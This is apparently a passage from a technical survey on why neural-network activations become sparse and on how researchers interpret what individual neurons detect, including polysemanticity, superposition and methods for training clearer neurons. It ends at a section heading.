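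Measurements during training fit this explanation. Li and colleagues trained the language model BERT with ReLU and found that its pre-activations were centred on zero at the start and quickly shifted to negative values. In T5, the share of active neurons fell early and then stayed fairly stable. In Wild and Anderson's six-layer model, the share fell first in the last layer and then in each earlier layer, in nearly perfect order. This suggests that the effect begins near the output, although the theorem does not explain how it would spread to earlier layers.

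### How neurons become selective without biases

Li and colleagues write the MLP without a bias term, and T5 has no biases in its MLP blocks, so learned negative biases cannot be the whole cause of sparsity. Without a bias term, a neuron's effective bias is r·μ, where r is its read vector and μ is the average input.

Training can lower r·μ by turning the read vector r slightly away from the average input μ. Suppose r has length 1, μ has length 10, and the inputs vary with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. If r is perpendicular to μ, the neuron fires half the time. Giving r a component of −0.2 along μ lowers the average pre-activation to −2, and the firing rate falls to about 2%. This component accounts for only 4% of r's squared length.

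A neuron's average input can also change while its own weights stay the same. Wild and Anderson found signs of this before training. They drew the starting weights of every layer from the same distribution, yet the share of neurons that fired at least once in the first batch fell steadily from 97.0% in the first layer to 87.5% in the last. They conclude that even layers with random weights can shift the inputs of later layers and make activations sparser.

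A neuron whose average pre-activation is zero can still fire rarely if the distribution of its pre-activations is skewed. For example, a feature that is present 5% of the time with strength 1 deviates from its average by 0.95 when present and by −0.05 when absent. A neuron that receives only this deviation as input and has no bias fires on 5% of inputs. However, when the feature is absent, interference of more than 0.05 would activate the neuron by mistake, so a reliable detector still needs a threshold.

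This possibility matters for the OPT models. Their effective biases are very weak, so a strongly negative average may not be the main reason their neurons are inactive.

### Labels, natural data and spare capacity

Sparsity might instead come from what the network learns. Meaningful labels or regularities in natural images could lead to compact representations, or a large network might need only a few of its neurons to fit its training data. Li and colleagues tested these ideas by training a vision transformer (ViT) on altered versions of an image dataset.

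| Training data | Share of active neurons after training |
|---|---|
| Real images, with all labels random | below 10% in every layer |
| Random pixels in place of each image | below 10% in every layer |
| New random images and labels at every step | about 10 to 20% in the fifth to eighth layers |

The first experiment shows that sparsity does not require informative labels. When Li and colleagues replaced 50% or 70% of the labels with random ones, the activations became sparser than with correct labels. When they replaced all the labels, the first five layers became sparser and the other seven denser. The second experiment uses images made of independent random pixels, which have no compact description, so it removes the structure of natural images.

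In both cases, the network could still memorise a fixed set of images. The third experiment prevents this by using an unlimited supply of random images with random labels. No example repeats, so no network of practical size can fit them. This makes it the strongest of the three tests, and even here far fewer than half of the neurons were active.

So none of the three factors is necessary for sparsity, but the data still affects how sparse the activations are. The middle layers, with 10 to 20% of their neurons active, are considerably denser than those of the normal model. Because the other explanations failed, Li and colleagues tentatively infer that the training process causes sparsity. They ran the three tests on a vision transformer, and a language model could respond differently.

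They also trained networks with a single hidden layer of 32 to 131,072 neurons on small images of handwritten digits or random substitutes for them. On a fixed set of random images, the share of active neurons was low in narrow networks, highest near the minimum width needed to fit the data, and low again in wider networks. On unlimited random data, the share was close to zero, and the networks did no better than guessing.

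That last result is what we would expect from the gradient argument. If labels are random and never repeat, the write vectors cannot learn anything useful about the target, so nothing opposes the downward push. By the same reasoning, ViT's activations should be very sparse on such data, but its middle layers became denser. The single-layer argument evidently does not apply directly to deep networks.

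### Rare features and selective detectors

Another explanation is that sparsity is a side effect of learning to detect specific things. A neuron that detects a phrase in a legal document, for example, outputs zero on most text, so activations become sparse if training builds many such neurons. High thresholds, which help neurons avoid false alarms, make activations sparser still, as they do for conjunctions in superposition.

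Wild and Anderson propose a version of this that they call feature specificity, based on their hypothesis that late layers encode information mainly in which neurons fire. Such a layer needs more neurons because an on-off signal carries less information than a graded one. Most of these neurons should be off for any one token.

However, the amount of information a neuron can convey would not by itself favour sparsity. An on-off neuron can convey up to one bit per token if it fires half the time, but at most 0.18 bits if it fires 2.7% of the time. Sparse firing must therefore have some other advantage, such as making the detectors easier for later layers to use, or another cause.

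Li and colleagues' experiments also suggest that selective detection is not the whole explanation. A network that memorises random labels may still build detectors for individual images, but activations are sparse even when a network trains on unlimited random data, which contains nothing useful to detect. Selective detection more plausibly explains why some layers and neurons fire more rarely than others. Sparsity could also cause selectivity, if training first makes a neuron mostly silent and the neuron then specialises in the few inputs that still activate it.

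### Noise in the input

Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*, found that sparsity and specialisation can arise together. They trained networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons to reconstruct images from inputs with added random noise. The more noise they added, the fewer neurons fired, even though the training objective did not penalise activations.

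Training makes activations sparse because a silent neuron blocks noise. Suppose noise changes a neuron's pre-activation by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. If the pre-activation would otherwise be zero, the noise raises the average output from 0 to 0.40, because ReLU removes the negative fluctuations and keeps the positive ones. If it would be −1, the noise raises the average output to only 0.08, and at −2 to less than 0.01. If the pre-activation is far above the neuron's threshold, the noise barely changes the average output, but the output still fluctuates by the full amount of the noise.

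Bricken and colleagues show that noisy training therefore implicitly favours three properties:

- neurons that are off for most inputs
- pre-activations far from zero on either side, so that noise rarely switches a neuron on or off
- read vectors that differ from one another, so that the noise does not affect many neurons in the same way

Larger weights do not help, because they amplify the noise as much as the signal. It works better to combine a negative bias with a read vector that responds strongly to one distinctive feature, and the trained networks had both. With enough noise, many of their neurons responded to edges at particular angles or to small spots, much like cells in the visual system.

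In networks with 10,000 hidden neurons, the biases all converged to about the same negative value. Replacing them with a single shared bias gave nearly the same sparsity and performance. This helps explain how a language model without stored biases could still have sparse activations, since one constant component in its input can supply a threshold for the whole layer.

The effect also appeared in a small GPT-2 language model with three MLP layers. Bricken and colleagues added noise before each MLP for 200,000 steps, then removed it. After training at one fairly high noise level, the share of active neurons in the three layers was 6%, 2% and 13%, compared with 17%, 18% and 30% in a model trained without noise. The two models' performance did not differ significantly. In AlexNet, an older image classifier, accuracy on new images fell from 82% to about 62% and did not recover after the noise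 was removed.

This account does not fully explain sparsity in ordinary training, which does not usually add noise of this kind. The GPT-2 model without added noise already had far fewer than half of its neurons active, so something else must have contributed. Noise also does not always produce sparsity. One network trained with noise, a low learning rate and large batches kept about half of its neurons active, and its biases never changed.

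Interference between features might act like noise in ordinary networks, since it also adds small errors to each neuron's input. If so, training would favour thresholds high enough to ignore these errors, even without added noise. This remains a conjecture, because the experiments used random noise unrelated to the features.

### Flat minima

Training itself introduces randomness, because each step estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples. Many researchers think this randomness steers training towards flat minima, where small changes to the weights hardly increase the loss. Silent neurons contribute to flatness, because if a neuron is well below its threshold for some input, a small change to its read vector has no effect on the output for that input.

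Peng, Qi and colleagues (2023) use this observation to explain sparsity in *A Theoretical Explanation of Activation Sparsity through Flat Minima and Adversarial Robustness*. They argue that flatness requires the network to tolerate small disturbances in its weights and hidden activations, and that switching neurons off is one way to do this. Shrinking the weights could also make the network tolerant, so they give reasons why training does not do that. Their theorem for transformers assumes training with random disturbances to the weights, or with a method such as dropout, which randomly sets some values to zero and which Li and colleagues used for T5.

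In a later paper, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards the Connection between Activation Sparsity and Flat Minima*, derive an exact equation for deep ReLU networks. For a single token, the gradient of the loss with respect to a neuron's read vector is gx if the neuron fires and zero otherwise, where g is the derivative of the loss with respect to the neuron's output and x is the layer's input. The squared length of this gradient is g²‖x‖². Adding these squares over all the neurons in the layer, and averaging the total over the training data, gives a quantity G. Therefore

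average number of active neurons = G ÷ (average of g²‖x‖² over active neurons).

Peng and colleagues prove that G equals a measure of the curvature of the loss plus a related measure for the predicted probabilities. They call the sum "augmented flatness", although a lower value means a flatter solution. If G is 12 and an active neuron contributes 0.5 on average, 24 neurons are active. A flatter solution with G = 6 and the same average contribution would have 12 active neurons.

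The equation holds for any ReLU network, trained or not, so it cannot by itself explain why the number of active neurons falls during training. That depends on how G and the denominator change. Peng and colleagues measured both while training a vision transformer and found that G increased, but more slowly than the denominator. The activations therefore became sparser even though the solution, as measured by G, did not become flatter. In the example, if G doubled to 24 while the average contribution rose fourfold to 2, there would also be 12 active neurons.

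Two other details weaken the connection between flatness and sparsity. When a network processes several tokens at once, the equation uses the flatness of an imaginary network with a separate copy of the MLP weights for each token. Late in training on a large image dataset, activations became less sparse. The suspected cause is a decrease in the learned constants in the normalisation layers, which would reduce ‖x‖ and therefore the equation's denominator.

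Peng and colleagues used the equation to find ways to increase sparsity. They set a lower limit on those constants, added separate learned biases for different tokens, and changed the activation function. These changes improved sparsity by at least 36% relative to standard transformers in tests on images and text. The result supports the idea that the terms in the equation affect sparsity, but it does not show that ordinary training produces sparsity by moving toward flatter solutions.

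### Large step sizes

The size of each training step may also matter. *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features* (Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues, 2022) studied stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the basic method that updates weights after each small batch. With large steps, the weights can jump from one side of a valley in the loss to the other instead of settling at the bottom. The loss stops falling for a while, but the weights keep moving at random, and this movement favours sparse solutions. The longer the large steps continued, the sparser the learned representations became.

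Andriushchenko and colleagues support this with theory for simple models. According to Peng and colleagues, the proof of sparsity covers only two-layer "diagonal" networks, in which each hidden unit receives a single input. For general deep networks, the claim is a conjecture based on experiments.

Other experiments support this. Larger learning rates gave sparser activations in Li and colleagues' networks with one hidden layer. In Wild and Anderson's transformer, the share of neurons that fired at least once in a batch fell from 77.2% to 69.7% when they raised the peak learning rate from 0.001 to 0.003. At 0.005, the share was almost the same, at 69.9%. This measure covers a whole batch, so it does not show how many neurons were active on each token.

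### Smooth and gated units

Pre-activations can also drift negative without ReLU. Li and colleagues found a similar shift when they trained BERT with GELU. With tanh, an S-shaped function, the pre-activations were distributed differently, the activations were not sparse, and accuracy was considerably lower. Unlike GELU, tanh does not output values close to zero for strongly negative inputs.

The gradient argument also applies to GELU, except that gradient descent raises some pre-activations instead of lowering them. For a smooth function φ and random write vectors, the average derivative of the loss with respect to the pre-activation p is proportional to φ(p)φ′(p), where φ′ is the slope of φ. This product is positive when p is positive, so gradient descent lowers p. Between about −0.75 and 0, GELU's output is negative and its slope is positive, so gradient descent raises p towards zero. Below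 −0.75, the output and slope are both negative, so gradient descent lowers p again. If the pre-activations start out normally distributed around zero, gradient descent lowers them on average.

In a gated neuron, this push applies to the gate and grows with the square of the up-projection. But training can also reduce the neuron's output by shrinking the up-projection while leaving the gate open. The argument for closed gates is therefore weaker than the argument for inactive ReLU neurons.

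The flatness account suggests that zero slope, rather than zero output, protects a network from small changes to a neuron's read vector. In ReLU, the flat part of the function is also where the output is zero. Peng and colleagues separated the two by training a vision transformer with activation functions they designed to have a nonzero output on the flat part. In most MLP blocks, at least 70% of the pre-activations still ended up on the flat part.

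A tendency towards small activations does not easily explain this result. However, Peng and colleagues also added their extra biases to strengthen the effect, and the functions were highly artificial. GELU and SiLU have no perfectly flat region, but they become nearly flat for strongly negative inputs. If inputs drifted towards that region, many activations would be small but not exactly zero.

### Training for sparsity on purpose

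Developers can also impose sparsity with a top-k layer, which keeps the k largest activations for each token and sets the rest to zero. Li and colleagues trained T5 and ViT this way and found little loss in performance if k was large enough. When k was 256, or about 8% of the neurons in an MLP block, ViT's accuracy fell by around 0.3 percentage points.

In a smaller image classification task, a top-k model with k = 128 reached 74.83% accuracy, compared with 74.85% for the standard model. The top-k model was also more robust to wrong training labels. When 80% of the labels were wrong, it reached 30.80% accuracy, while the standard model reached 25.35%.

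An ordinary ReLU neuron fires whenever its weighted sum exceeds a fixed threshold, but a neuron in a top-k layer must also be among the k most active. It may have the same pre-activation on two tokens but fire only on the first, because other neurons responded more strongly to the second. If it doesn't fire, that is therefore weaker evidence that a feature is absent than it would be for an ordinary ReLU neuron.

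An L1 penalty is a more gradual method. It adds the sum of the activations' absolute values, multiplied by a chosen weight, to the training loss. The penalty pushes every active neuron down with the same force, however small its activation, so many activations reach exactly zero. Li and colleagues tested several penalty weights on the same classification task.

| Weight of the L1 penalty | Active neurons | Accuracy |
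|---|---|---|
| none | 5.67% | 74.85% |
| 0.001 | 5.39% | 75.03% |
| 0.01 | 4.52% | 74.98% |
| 0.1 | 3.34% | 74.55% |
| 1 | 1.60% | 73.21% |

The first two penalties did not measurably reduce accuracy. The strongest removed more than two thirds of the remaining activity but reduced accuracy by 1.6 percentage points. An L2 penalty, which uses the squares of the activations, pushes small activations toward zero only weakly. The strongest L2 penalty still left 3.08% of the neurons active, with an accuracy of 74.49%.

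Cetin and colleagues also used an L1 penalty in March 2026 to reach more than 99% zeros. Their penalty is the average of |h| over all layers, tokens and neurons, where h is the gate's output multiplied by the up-projection. When a ReLU gate is closed, h is exactly zero, so the penalty favors closed gates.

The penalty itself has a negligible effect on performance, but a developer who starts from a SiLU model must also consider the effect of switching to ReLU. Cetin and colleagues acknowledge that smooth gates, such as SiLU, have small but consistent advantages over ReLU gates, which agrees with Shazeer's comparison.

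Imposed sparsity can also be misleading if it comes from neurons that never fire. Bricken and colleagues found that an L1 penalty permanently silenced most of the neurons in their networks. Such a network is equivalent to a smaller one in which most neurons are active, so its high share of zeros does not mean the remaining neurons are selective.

### Why some neurons die

The usual explanation for dead neurons is that an unusual batch of examples causes a large update, which pushes a ReLU neuron below its threshold for every input. The neuron then receives no gradient and stays inactive. Wild and Anderson dispute that this is the main cause in transformers, because they expect such accidents to be about equally common throughout training or more common at higher learning rates.

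In Wild and Anderson's model, few neurons turned off during the first 8,000 steps, and then the number rose sharply. By the end of training, 83.8% of the neurons in the first layer had gone from active to unused, compared with 3.8% in the last. Wild and Anderson conclude that the model was settling on a particular set of features.

They point out that the first 8,000 steps included the highest learning rate, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because the wave of neuron deaths also happened at close to that rate. The rate fell very slowly after its peak, and if the decline lasted for the full million steps, it would still have been above 99% of the peak at step 50,000. The uneven timing and the differences between layers are still hard to explain by accidents alone.

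The learning rate appears to affect how many neurons a layer uses. At a peak rate of 0.001, the first layer used 37.4% of its neurons over a batch. It used only 13.3% at 0.003 but 19.9% at 0.005, so a higher rate did not always leave more neurons unused.

The optimiser can also kill neurons. Adam, a common training method, updates each weight using a running average of past gradients, so a neuron's weights keep changing for a while after it stops activating. With the usual setting, this average shrinks by 10% per step, and the leftover updates add up to about nine times the last update before the neuron stopped activating. If these updates reduce the neuron's weighted input, they move it further below its threshold. Adam can also make an unusually large update when a neuron becomes active again after a long inactive period.

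Bricken and colleagues suspect that this explains the dead neurons in their experiments. In networks with one hidden layer, neurons died only after the network had become sparse, and their deaths did not affect the loss. Changing the optimiser and using larger batches prevented the deaths, also without affecting the loss. In some deeper networks, however, neurons died early in training and accounted for much of the apparent sparsity. Switching from Adam to SGD solved this in a three-layer network, and its activations remained sparse because each surviving neuron fired on only some inputs.

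## What a neuron's firing shows about what it detects

The simplest way to find out what a neuron detects is to look at the inputs that make it fire. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, says that a neuron in a language model corresponds to the concept "blue" if its activation is large whenever the word is "blue" and close to zero otherwise, and if changing the activation shifts the model's output towards or away from blue things. These conditions need different kinds of evidence, and a neuron can meet one without meeting the others.

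### From activations to a description

Researchers usually run many inputs through the network, collect those that activate the neuron most strongly, and name a property these inputs share. They then use that property to predict the neuron's activations on new inputs, and ablate the neuron to see how the output changes.

| Step | What success shows | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Collect the strongest activations | some inputs that make the neuron fire | what causes weaker activations |
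| Name a shared property | a plausible hypothesis | other properties that the same inputs share |
| Predict new activations | the description works on inputs like those tested | other inputs, and whether the network uses the neuron |
| Ablate the neuron | the network needs it for some outputs | which feature it detects |

Network dissection is an early version of this procedure. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) describes it for a network that classifies scenes in photographs. For each neuron, the method marks the parts of images where the activation is in the neuron's top 1%. A separate model marks the parts that show a known concept, such as snow. The match score is the area both mark divided by the area either marks. If the method marks 100 pixels for the neuron, the model marks 150 for snow, and 80 are in both, the score is 80/170, or 0.47.

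Many neurons in the later layers matched objects or their parts, such as planes, heads and fur. Setting a "snow" neuron to zero reduced accuracy on ski resorts by 9 to 10%, so the classifier was using it. But the 1% cut-off is far above zero for many neurons, so a good match gives little information about weaker activations.

OpenAI researchers automated the procedure for language models in 2023. As *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) recounts, GPT-4 read five 64-token excerpts that strongly activated a neuron and wrote a description of the neuron. It then used only that description to predict the neuron's activations on other text. The description's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. Only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL had descriptions that scored 0.8 or higher.

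Such scores depend on the test text. A neuron that fires on one token in 1,000 has about a 73% chance of not firing at all in five random excerpts of this length, which leaves nothing to correlate. The researchers therefore also tested on a mix of random excerpts and excerpts with strong activations, which biases the score towards the neuron's strongest responses.

### When the strongest activations mislead

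Suppose a ReLU neuron has weights of 3 on features A and B, weights of 2 on C and D, and a bias of −3.5. One feature contributes at most 3, so it cannot activate the neuron alone, but any two contribute at least 4. The neuron therefore activates when at least two of the four features are present. If each feature is present on 1% of tokens, independently of the others, the neuron should activate on about 592 of every million tokens.

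| Features present | Output | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| A and B, with C or D | 4.5 | 2 |
| C and D, with A or B | 3.5 | 2 |
| A and B only | 2.5 | 98 |
| one of A and B, with one of C and D | 1.5 | 392 |
| C and D only | 0.5 | 98 |

Of the 20 strongest activations, 18 come from tokens with both A and B, so a researcher would probably describe the neuron as detecting "A and B". The neuron does fire whenever A and B are both present, but these tokens account for only 100 of its 592 activations, or 17%. The weaker activations also contribute most of the neuron's total output. Its outputs over all the tokens sum to 898, and only 28% of that comes from tokens with both A and B.

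In 2024, Oikarinen and Weng reported a similar problem in trained networks, where a neuron's weaker activations often come from inputs unlike those that activate it most strongly. Researchers can look for this problem by sampling activations of every strength, not just the highest. They can also test a specific alternative explanation by constructing inputs, such as text that contains C and D but neither A nor B.

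A rule such as "at least two of four" can describe a single concept. If the four features are the words "hereby", "pursuant", "clause" and "party", the neuron detects legal language, though no single word is enough to make it fire. The description "A and B" is too narrow because other pairs of these words also make the neuron fire.

### Logical descriptions

Mu and Andreas (2020) extended network dissection to describe neurons with formulas that combine concepts using AND, OR and NOT. They searched for the formula whose matching inputs overlap most with the inputs that activate the neuron. Longer formulas cover more of the example neuron's activations.

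| Formula | Overlap |
|---|---|
| A AND B | 0.17 |
| (A AND B) OR (C AND D) | 0.34 |
| (A OR B) AND (C OR D) | 0.67 |
| ((A OR B) AND (C OR D)) OR (A AND B) | 0.83 |

Adding "OR (C AND D)" to the last formula would bring the overlap to 1. But a formula can fit well even when the neuron has no single meaning, because OR can join any concepts. According to *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, Mu and Andreas noted that some neurons in vision models seem to fire on unrelated concepts. A formula only describes when a neuron fires, so somebody still has to judge whether the concepts in it belong together.

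### Detectors for cars and text patterns

Researchers can check a description of a neuron against its weights, without relying on activations. *Zoom In*, a 2020 paper led by Chris Olah, described a car detector in the image classifier InceptionV1. The neuron receives positive input from window and wheel detectors in earlier layers. If those earlier neurons are described correctly, their input explains why the neuron responds to cars.

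Whether the neuron fires only when both windows and wheels are present depends on its threshold. Most ordinary photographs of cars show both parts, so they can't be used to test this, but photographs of bicycles, which have wheels and no windows, could help.

Geva and colleagues proposed that each MLP neuron in a language model detects patterns in text and promotes particular next words (*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, 2021). They compared the neuron's read vector to a key and its write vector to a value stored under that key. A neuron that fires after "once upon a", for example, might write a vector that makes "time" more likely. But a neuron often fires on several different patterns. The neurons they examined in a small language model fired on an average of 3.6 patterns that people could identify.

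In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) started with a feature and looked for neurons that represent it. They trained probes that could read only one or a few neurons. According to Feucht and Bau, this method found single neurons in the middle layers for properties such as "this text is Python code". It also found neurons in the early layers that respond to many rare, short word sequences.

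Such a search can miss neurons whose categories differ from the researcher's. A small model might have one neuron for text in capital letters, while a larger model has separate neurons for acronyms, constants in Python code and shouting online. A probe for capital letters would only partially match each of the larger model's three neurons, even if each neuron is highly specific.

### What ablation can miss

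Removing a neuron can leave the output unchanged even if the description of what it detects is correct, because other neurons may have the same effect. For example, *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) reports six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, each in a different layer, that promote words starting with a vowel after the article "an".

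To study these six neurons, Shilov and colleagues set the other MLP neurons in the same layers to zero, except for a few that are important for many inputs. They then removed every possible combination of the six. The table gives the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the model's original predictions. This divergence is zero if the predicted probabilities are identical and rises as they become more different.

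| Neurons kept | Divergence |
|---|---|
| all six | 0.06 |
| any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| only the strongest | 0.68 |
| none | 4.56 |

The strongest neuron can produce most of the group's effect by itself, yet removing it from the full group changes almost nothing. A researcher who ablated only that neuron might wrongly conclude that it has no role. Other groups are less redundant. In a group that copies names from earlier in the text, removing one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

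The effect of activating a neuron also depends on what the rest of the network is representing. Feucht and Bau describe an image-generating network in which switching on "door" neurons at a chosen place made the network draw a door there if the place was on a building, but not if it was in the sky.

### Descriptions of neurons in recent models

Recent work reports much better descriptions than the 2023 project did, although the tests differ. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) studies a language model with top-k layers, which keep only the strongest activations for each token. For each of 100 random neurons, GPT-4o-mini read the contexts that activated the neuron most strongly and wrote a description. It then used the description to predict whether each of 20 new examples activated the neuron. It was right 86.6% of the time. Half of the examples activated the neuron, so guessing would give 50%.

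That score was 43% higher than the score for an ordinary model with the same loss, which puts the ordinary model at about 61%. Each of 20 random neurons inspected by hand matched a specific concept, such as planning verbs, loud sounds or the moral at the end of a story. This is good evidence that training with a top-k constraint can make neurons easier to describe.

The test samples active examples in proportion to how strongly the neuron fires, so weak activations count for less. In the worked example, the description "A and B" would identify about 28% of the active examples and all the silent ones, for a score of about 64%. That is slightly above the ordinary model's average, even though the description misses five sixths of the neuron's activations. A partial description can therefore score well above 50%.

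*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges and colleagues, 2026) applies single-neuron analysis to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a recent openly available language model. According to Shilov and colleagues, it infers each neuron's role from the connections around it, and its short descriptions predict strong activations. That would extend the approach to a much more capable model than GPT-2 XL, but the problem of weak activations would remain open.

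A gated neuron's activations can be negative as well as positive, so researchers need to check its lowest activations as well as its highest. The neuron may respond to something different at each end of the range. Testing a formula such as "A AND B" on a smooth neuron also requires choosing the activation above which the neuron counts as firing.

### Neurons with several apparent meanings

The main objection to interpreting neurons as detectors is that many respond to things with no obvious connection. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) gives examples that Dreyer and colleagues found in the image classifier ResNet50 in 2024. One neuron responded to lipstick and wild boars, another to clock faces, combination locks and tall birds that walk on the ground, and a third to hedge mazes and toy terriers.

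Individual neurons also may not be the right units to describe. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues compared individual neurons in vision models with random weighted sums of neurons and found that the neurons did not seem easier to interpret. If the images that most strongly activate a random weighted sum also look alike, finding a common theme for a neuron is weak evidence that the network uses that neuron as a unit.

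Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) explain polysemantic neurons by superposition in *Toy Models of Superposition*. In their account, sharing a neuron does little harm if the features rarely occur together. For example, if one neuron responds to two unrelated features, each present on 0.1% of tokens, both are present on only about one token in a million.

Superposition is one possible explanation for polysemantic neurons. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* lists others, such as features whose directions are at right angles to one another but not aligned with the neurons. Suppose a layer with two neurons represents two features, with directions (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8). Each neuron responds to both features, but there is no superposition because the layer has only as many features as dimensions.

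In a layer of gated neurons, features can share neurons and still have directions at right angles, because gated neurons can output negative values. This is impossible in a ReLU layer if each feature's direction is the activation vector it produces by itself. Those vectors have no negative entries, so two of them can be at right angles only if no neuron responds to both features. Features that share a neuron in a ReLU layer therefore have overlapping directions. This overlap can occur even when the layer has enough neurons for every feature.

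Some trained networks show signs of polysemantic neurons even without a shortage of space. Adler and colleagues' small networks shared neurons between ANDs despite having twice as many neurons as ANDs. *MonoQPM* (2026) discusses an image classifier whose structure prevents superposition in its final features, but which still learned features that seem polysemantic. The MonoQPM method grouped the images that activate each such feature into clusters and treated each cluster as a separate concept. This reduced false activations, so separating the clusters was useful whatever had caused the mixing.

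Direct evidence for superposition is harder to obtain. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) describes a "student" network that learned to imitate a "teacher" layer using fewer neurons. The student had close copies of 9% of the teacher's neurons. By the study's measure, it also represented another 7% without having matching neurons for them, as expected under superposition. But the measure is weak, because the student's activations predicted the activations of that 7% only slightly better than those of neurons it supposedly did not represent, with scores of 0.62 and 0.53 (1 is perfect).

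### Superposition or generalisation

In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata argues that researchers had misread much of the evidence for polysemantic neurons. Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, had coauthored *Zoom In*, which presented an InceptionV1 neuron that fires for cat faces and the fronts of cars as a standard example of a neuron with unrelated meanings. He now argues that the neuron detects a V shape, which both kinds of image contain.

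This description makes predictions that "cats or cars" does not, and testing them can help separate a shared property from an arbitrary mixture. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron also fires for pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that it also responds to V-shaped flames and that rounded shapes have the opposite effect.

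The V shape may not fully describe what the neuron detects. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to make clear that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature. If a cat's face activates the neuron more than an equally sharp V elsewhere does, the neuron is partly a cat detector. Comparing its responses to matched images would show how much of its firing the shape explains.

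Cammarata attributes most remaining cases to "recursive generalisation", in which a neuron that detects one pattern comes to detect related ones. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, quotes his example of a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself". Each step is understandable, but the final phrase does not contain "iy". In superposition, by contrast, features can share a neuron without being related, because they are rarely active at the same time.

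An observer can easily miss the connection between the inputs that make a neuron fire. Cammarata found a neuron that fired mostly on "pr", but also on coded web addresses and some Bengali text. When he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found "pr" again.

In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, which can include small offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. The poles are presumably the positive and negative ends of a neuron's activation, which matter separately in a gated model like this one.

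thezvi warns against reading this as a rise from 1.7%, the share of neurons that Cammarata's 2023 project interpreted, to 90%. The two figures come from different models and use different standards. A closer comparison is GPT-2 XL, the model in the 2023 project. Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 of its neurons. The sample is large enough to put the random error at around four percentage points, but the result still depends on what counts as one meaning.

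Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, disputes this. IBTimes UK reports that he thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and that several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. He also doubts that explaining some of what a neuron does can guarantee a complete picture, because a neuron may play a different role when it fires together with others.

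The disagreement is partly about how neurons develop and partly about how useful descriptions of them are. Even if "iy" and "do it yourself" share a neuron for a good reason, someone who knew only the first pattern would not predict the second. But an understandable history, unlike an arbitrary mixture, could help researchers find a neuron's other patterns.

People can also find some connection between almost any two concepts after the fact. A fairer test would mix pairs of patterns from the same neuron with pairs from different neurons, then ask people to rate how closely the patterns in each pair are related without telling them which pairs are which. If generalisation explains why patterns share a neuron, people should rate the same-neuron pairs as clearly more related.

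Both explanations could also be correct, each for different neurons. The theorems of Hänni and colleagues show that unrelated features can share neurons, and small trained networks sometimes use such arrangements. Neither finding shows how often large language models use them. Cammarata's audit addresses that question more directly, but he calls the audit preliminary and his essay a working hypothesis.

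### Training clearer neurons

Another approach is to change training so that more neurons each respond to only one feature. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, tried this with small networks whose features they knew in advance. Each input contained an average of eight out of 512 possible features. A fixed random projection compressed the input into 64 numbers, and the network had to recover each feature's strength from them using a layer of 1,024 ReLU neurons.

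To measure how specific a neuron is, Jermyn and colleagues divided its response to its strongest feature by the sum of its responses to all features, presented one at a time. A neuron with responses of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 scores 0.6. They counted a neuron as responding to a single feature if it scored above 0.999.

Networks trained with different learning rates had the same loss but very different numbers of single-feature neurons. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had one such neuron each, five had two, and the remaining four had neurons that came close to the cut-off. Single-feature neurons had moderately negative biases, while the most polysemantic neurons had positive ones. A negative bias helps here by filtering out the interference from squeezing 512 features into 64 numbers.

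Jermyn and colleagues then used this pattern to influence training. They started the biases at about −1, low enough that no neuron fired. Neurons that don't fire receive no gradient, so the researchers added a small weight decay that gradually moved the biases towards zero until neurons began to fire. They switched the decay off for the second half of training. The networks then learned mostly single-feature neurons at every learning rate tested, and the loss was slightly lower.

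The method has several limits:

- Even the clearest networks kept about 64 highly polysemantic neurons, which together made a linear adjustment to the output.
- On a harder task that required absolute values, negative initial biases worked reliably only with a high learning rate or less weight decay.
- Giving each feature its own neuron requires at least as many neurons as features, and a simple attempt to reduce the computing cost with sparsity made the loss much worse.

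GELU networks gave similar results after a small change to the procedure. Most gated language models, however, have no stored bias to start at −1. Their thresholds come from the average input, so developers would have to adjust the read vectors along that input's direction instead.

The softmax linear unit, or SoLU, tries to achieve the same goal through competition between neurons. It multiplies each pre-activation by its softmax weight, which is larger for neurons with higher pre-activations:

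SoLU(zᵢ) = zᵢ · e^(zᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ).

If one of four neurons has a pre-activation of 4 and the others have 0, the outputs are 3.79, 0, 0 and 0. If all four have 2, the pre-activation vector has the same magnitude, but each output is 0.5. The function therefore produces a larger output for a feature that uses one neuron than for a feature spread across several.

Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic tested SoLU in language models in 2022. People who did not know which model each neuron came from found more neurons easy to interpret in the SoLU models than in ordinary ones. But the SoLU models needed an extra normalisation step to perform well, and this step can enlarge small outputs again. Features spread over many neurons may therefore survive as weak activations, which do not appear in lists of the strongest activations. Jermyn and colleagues also tried SoLU in their small networks but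 stopped without a clear result.

### Why sparse firing is not enough

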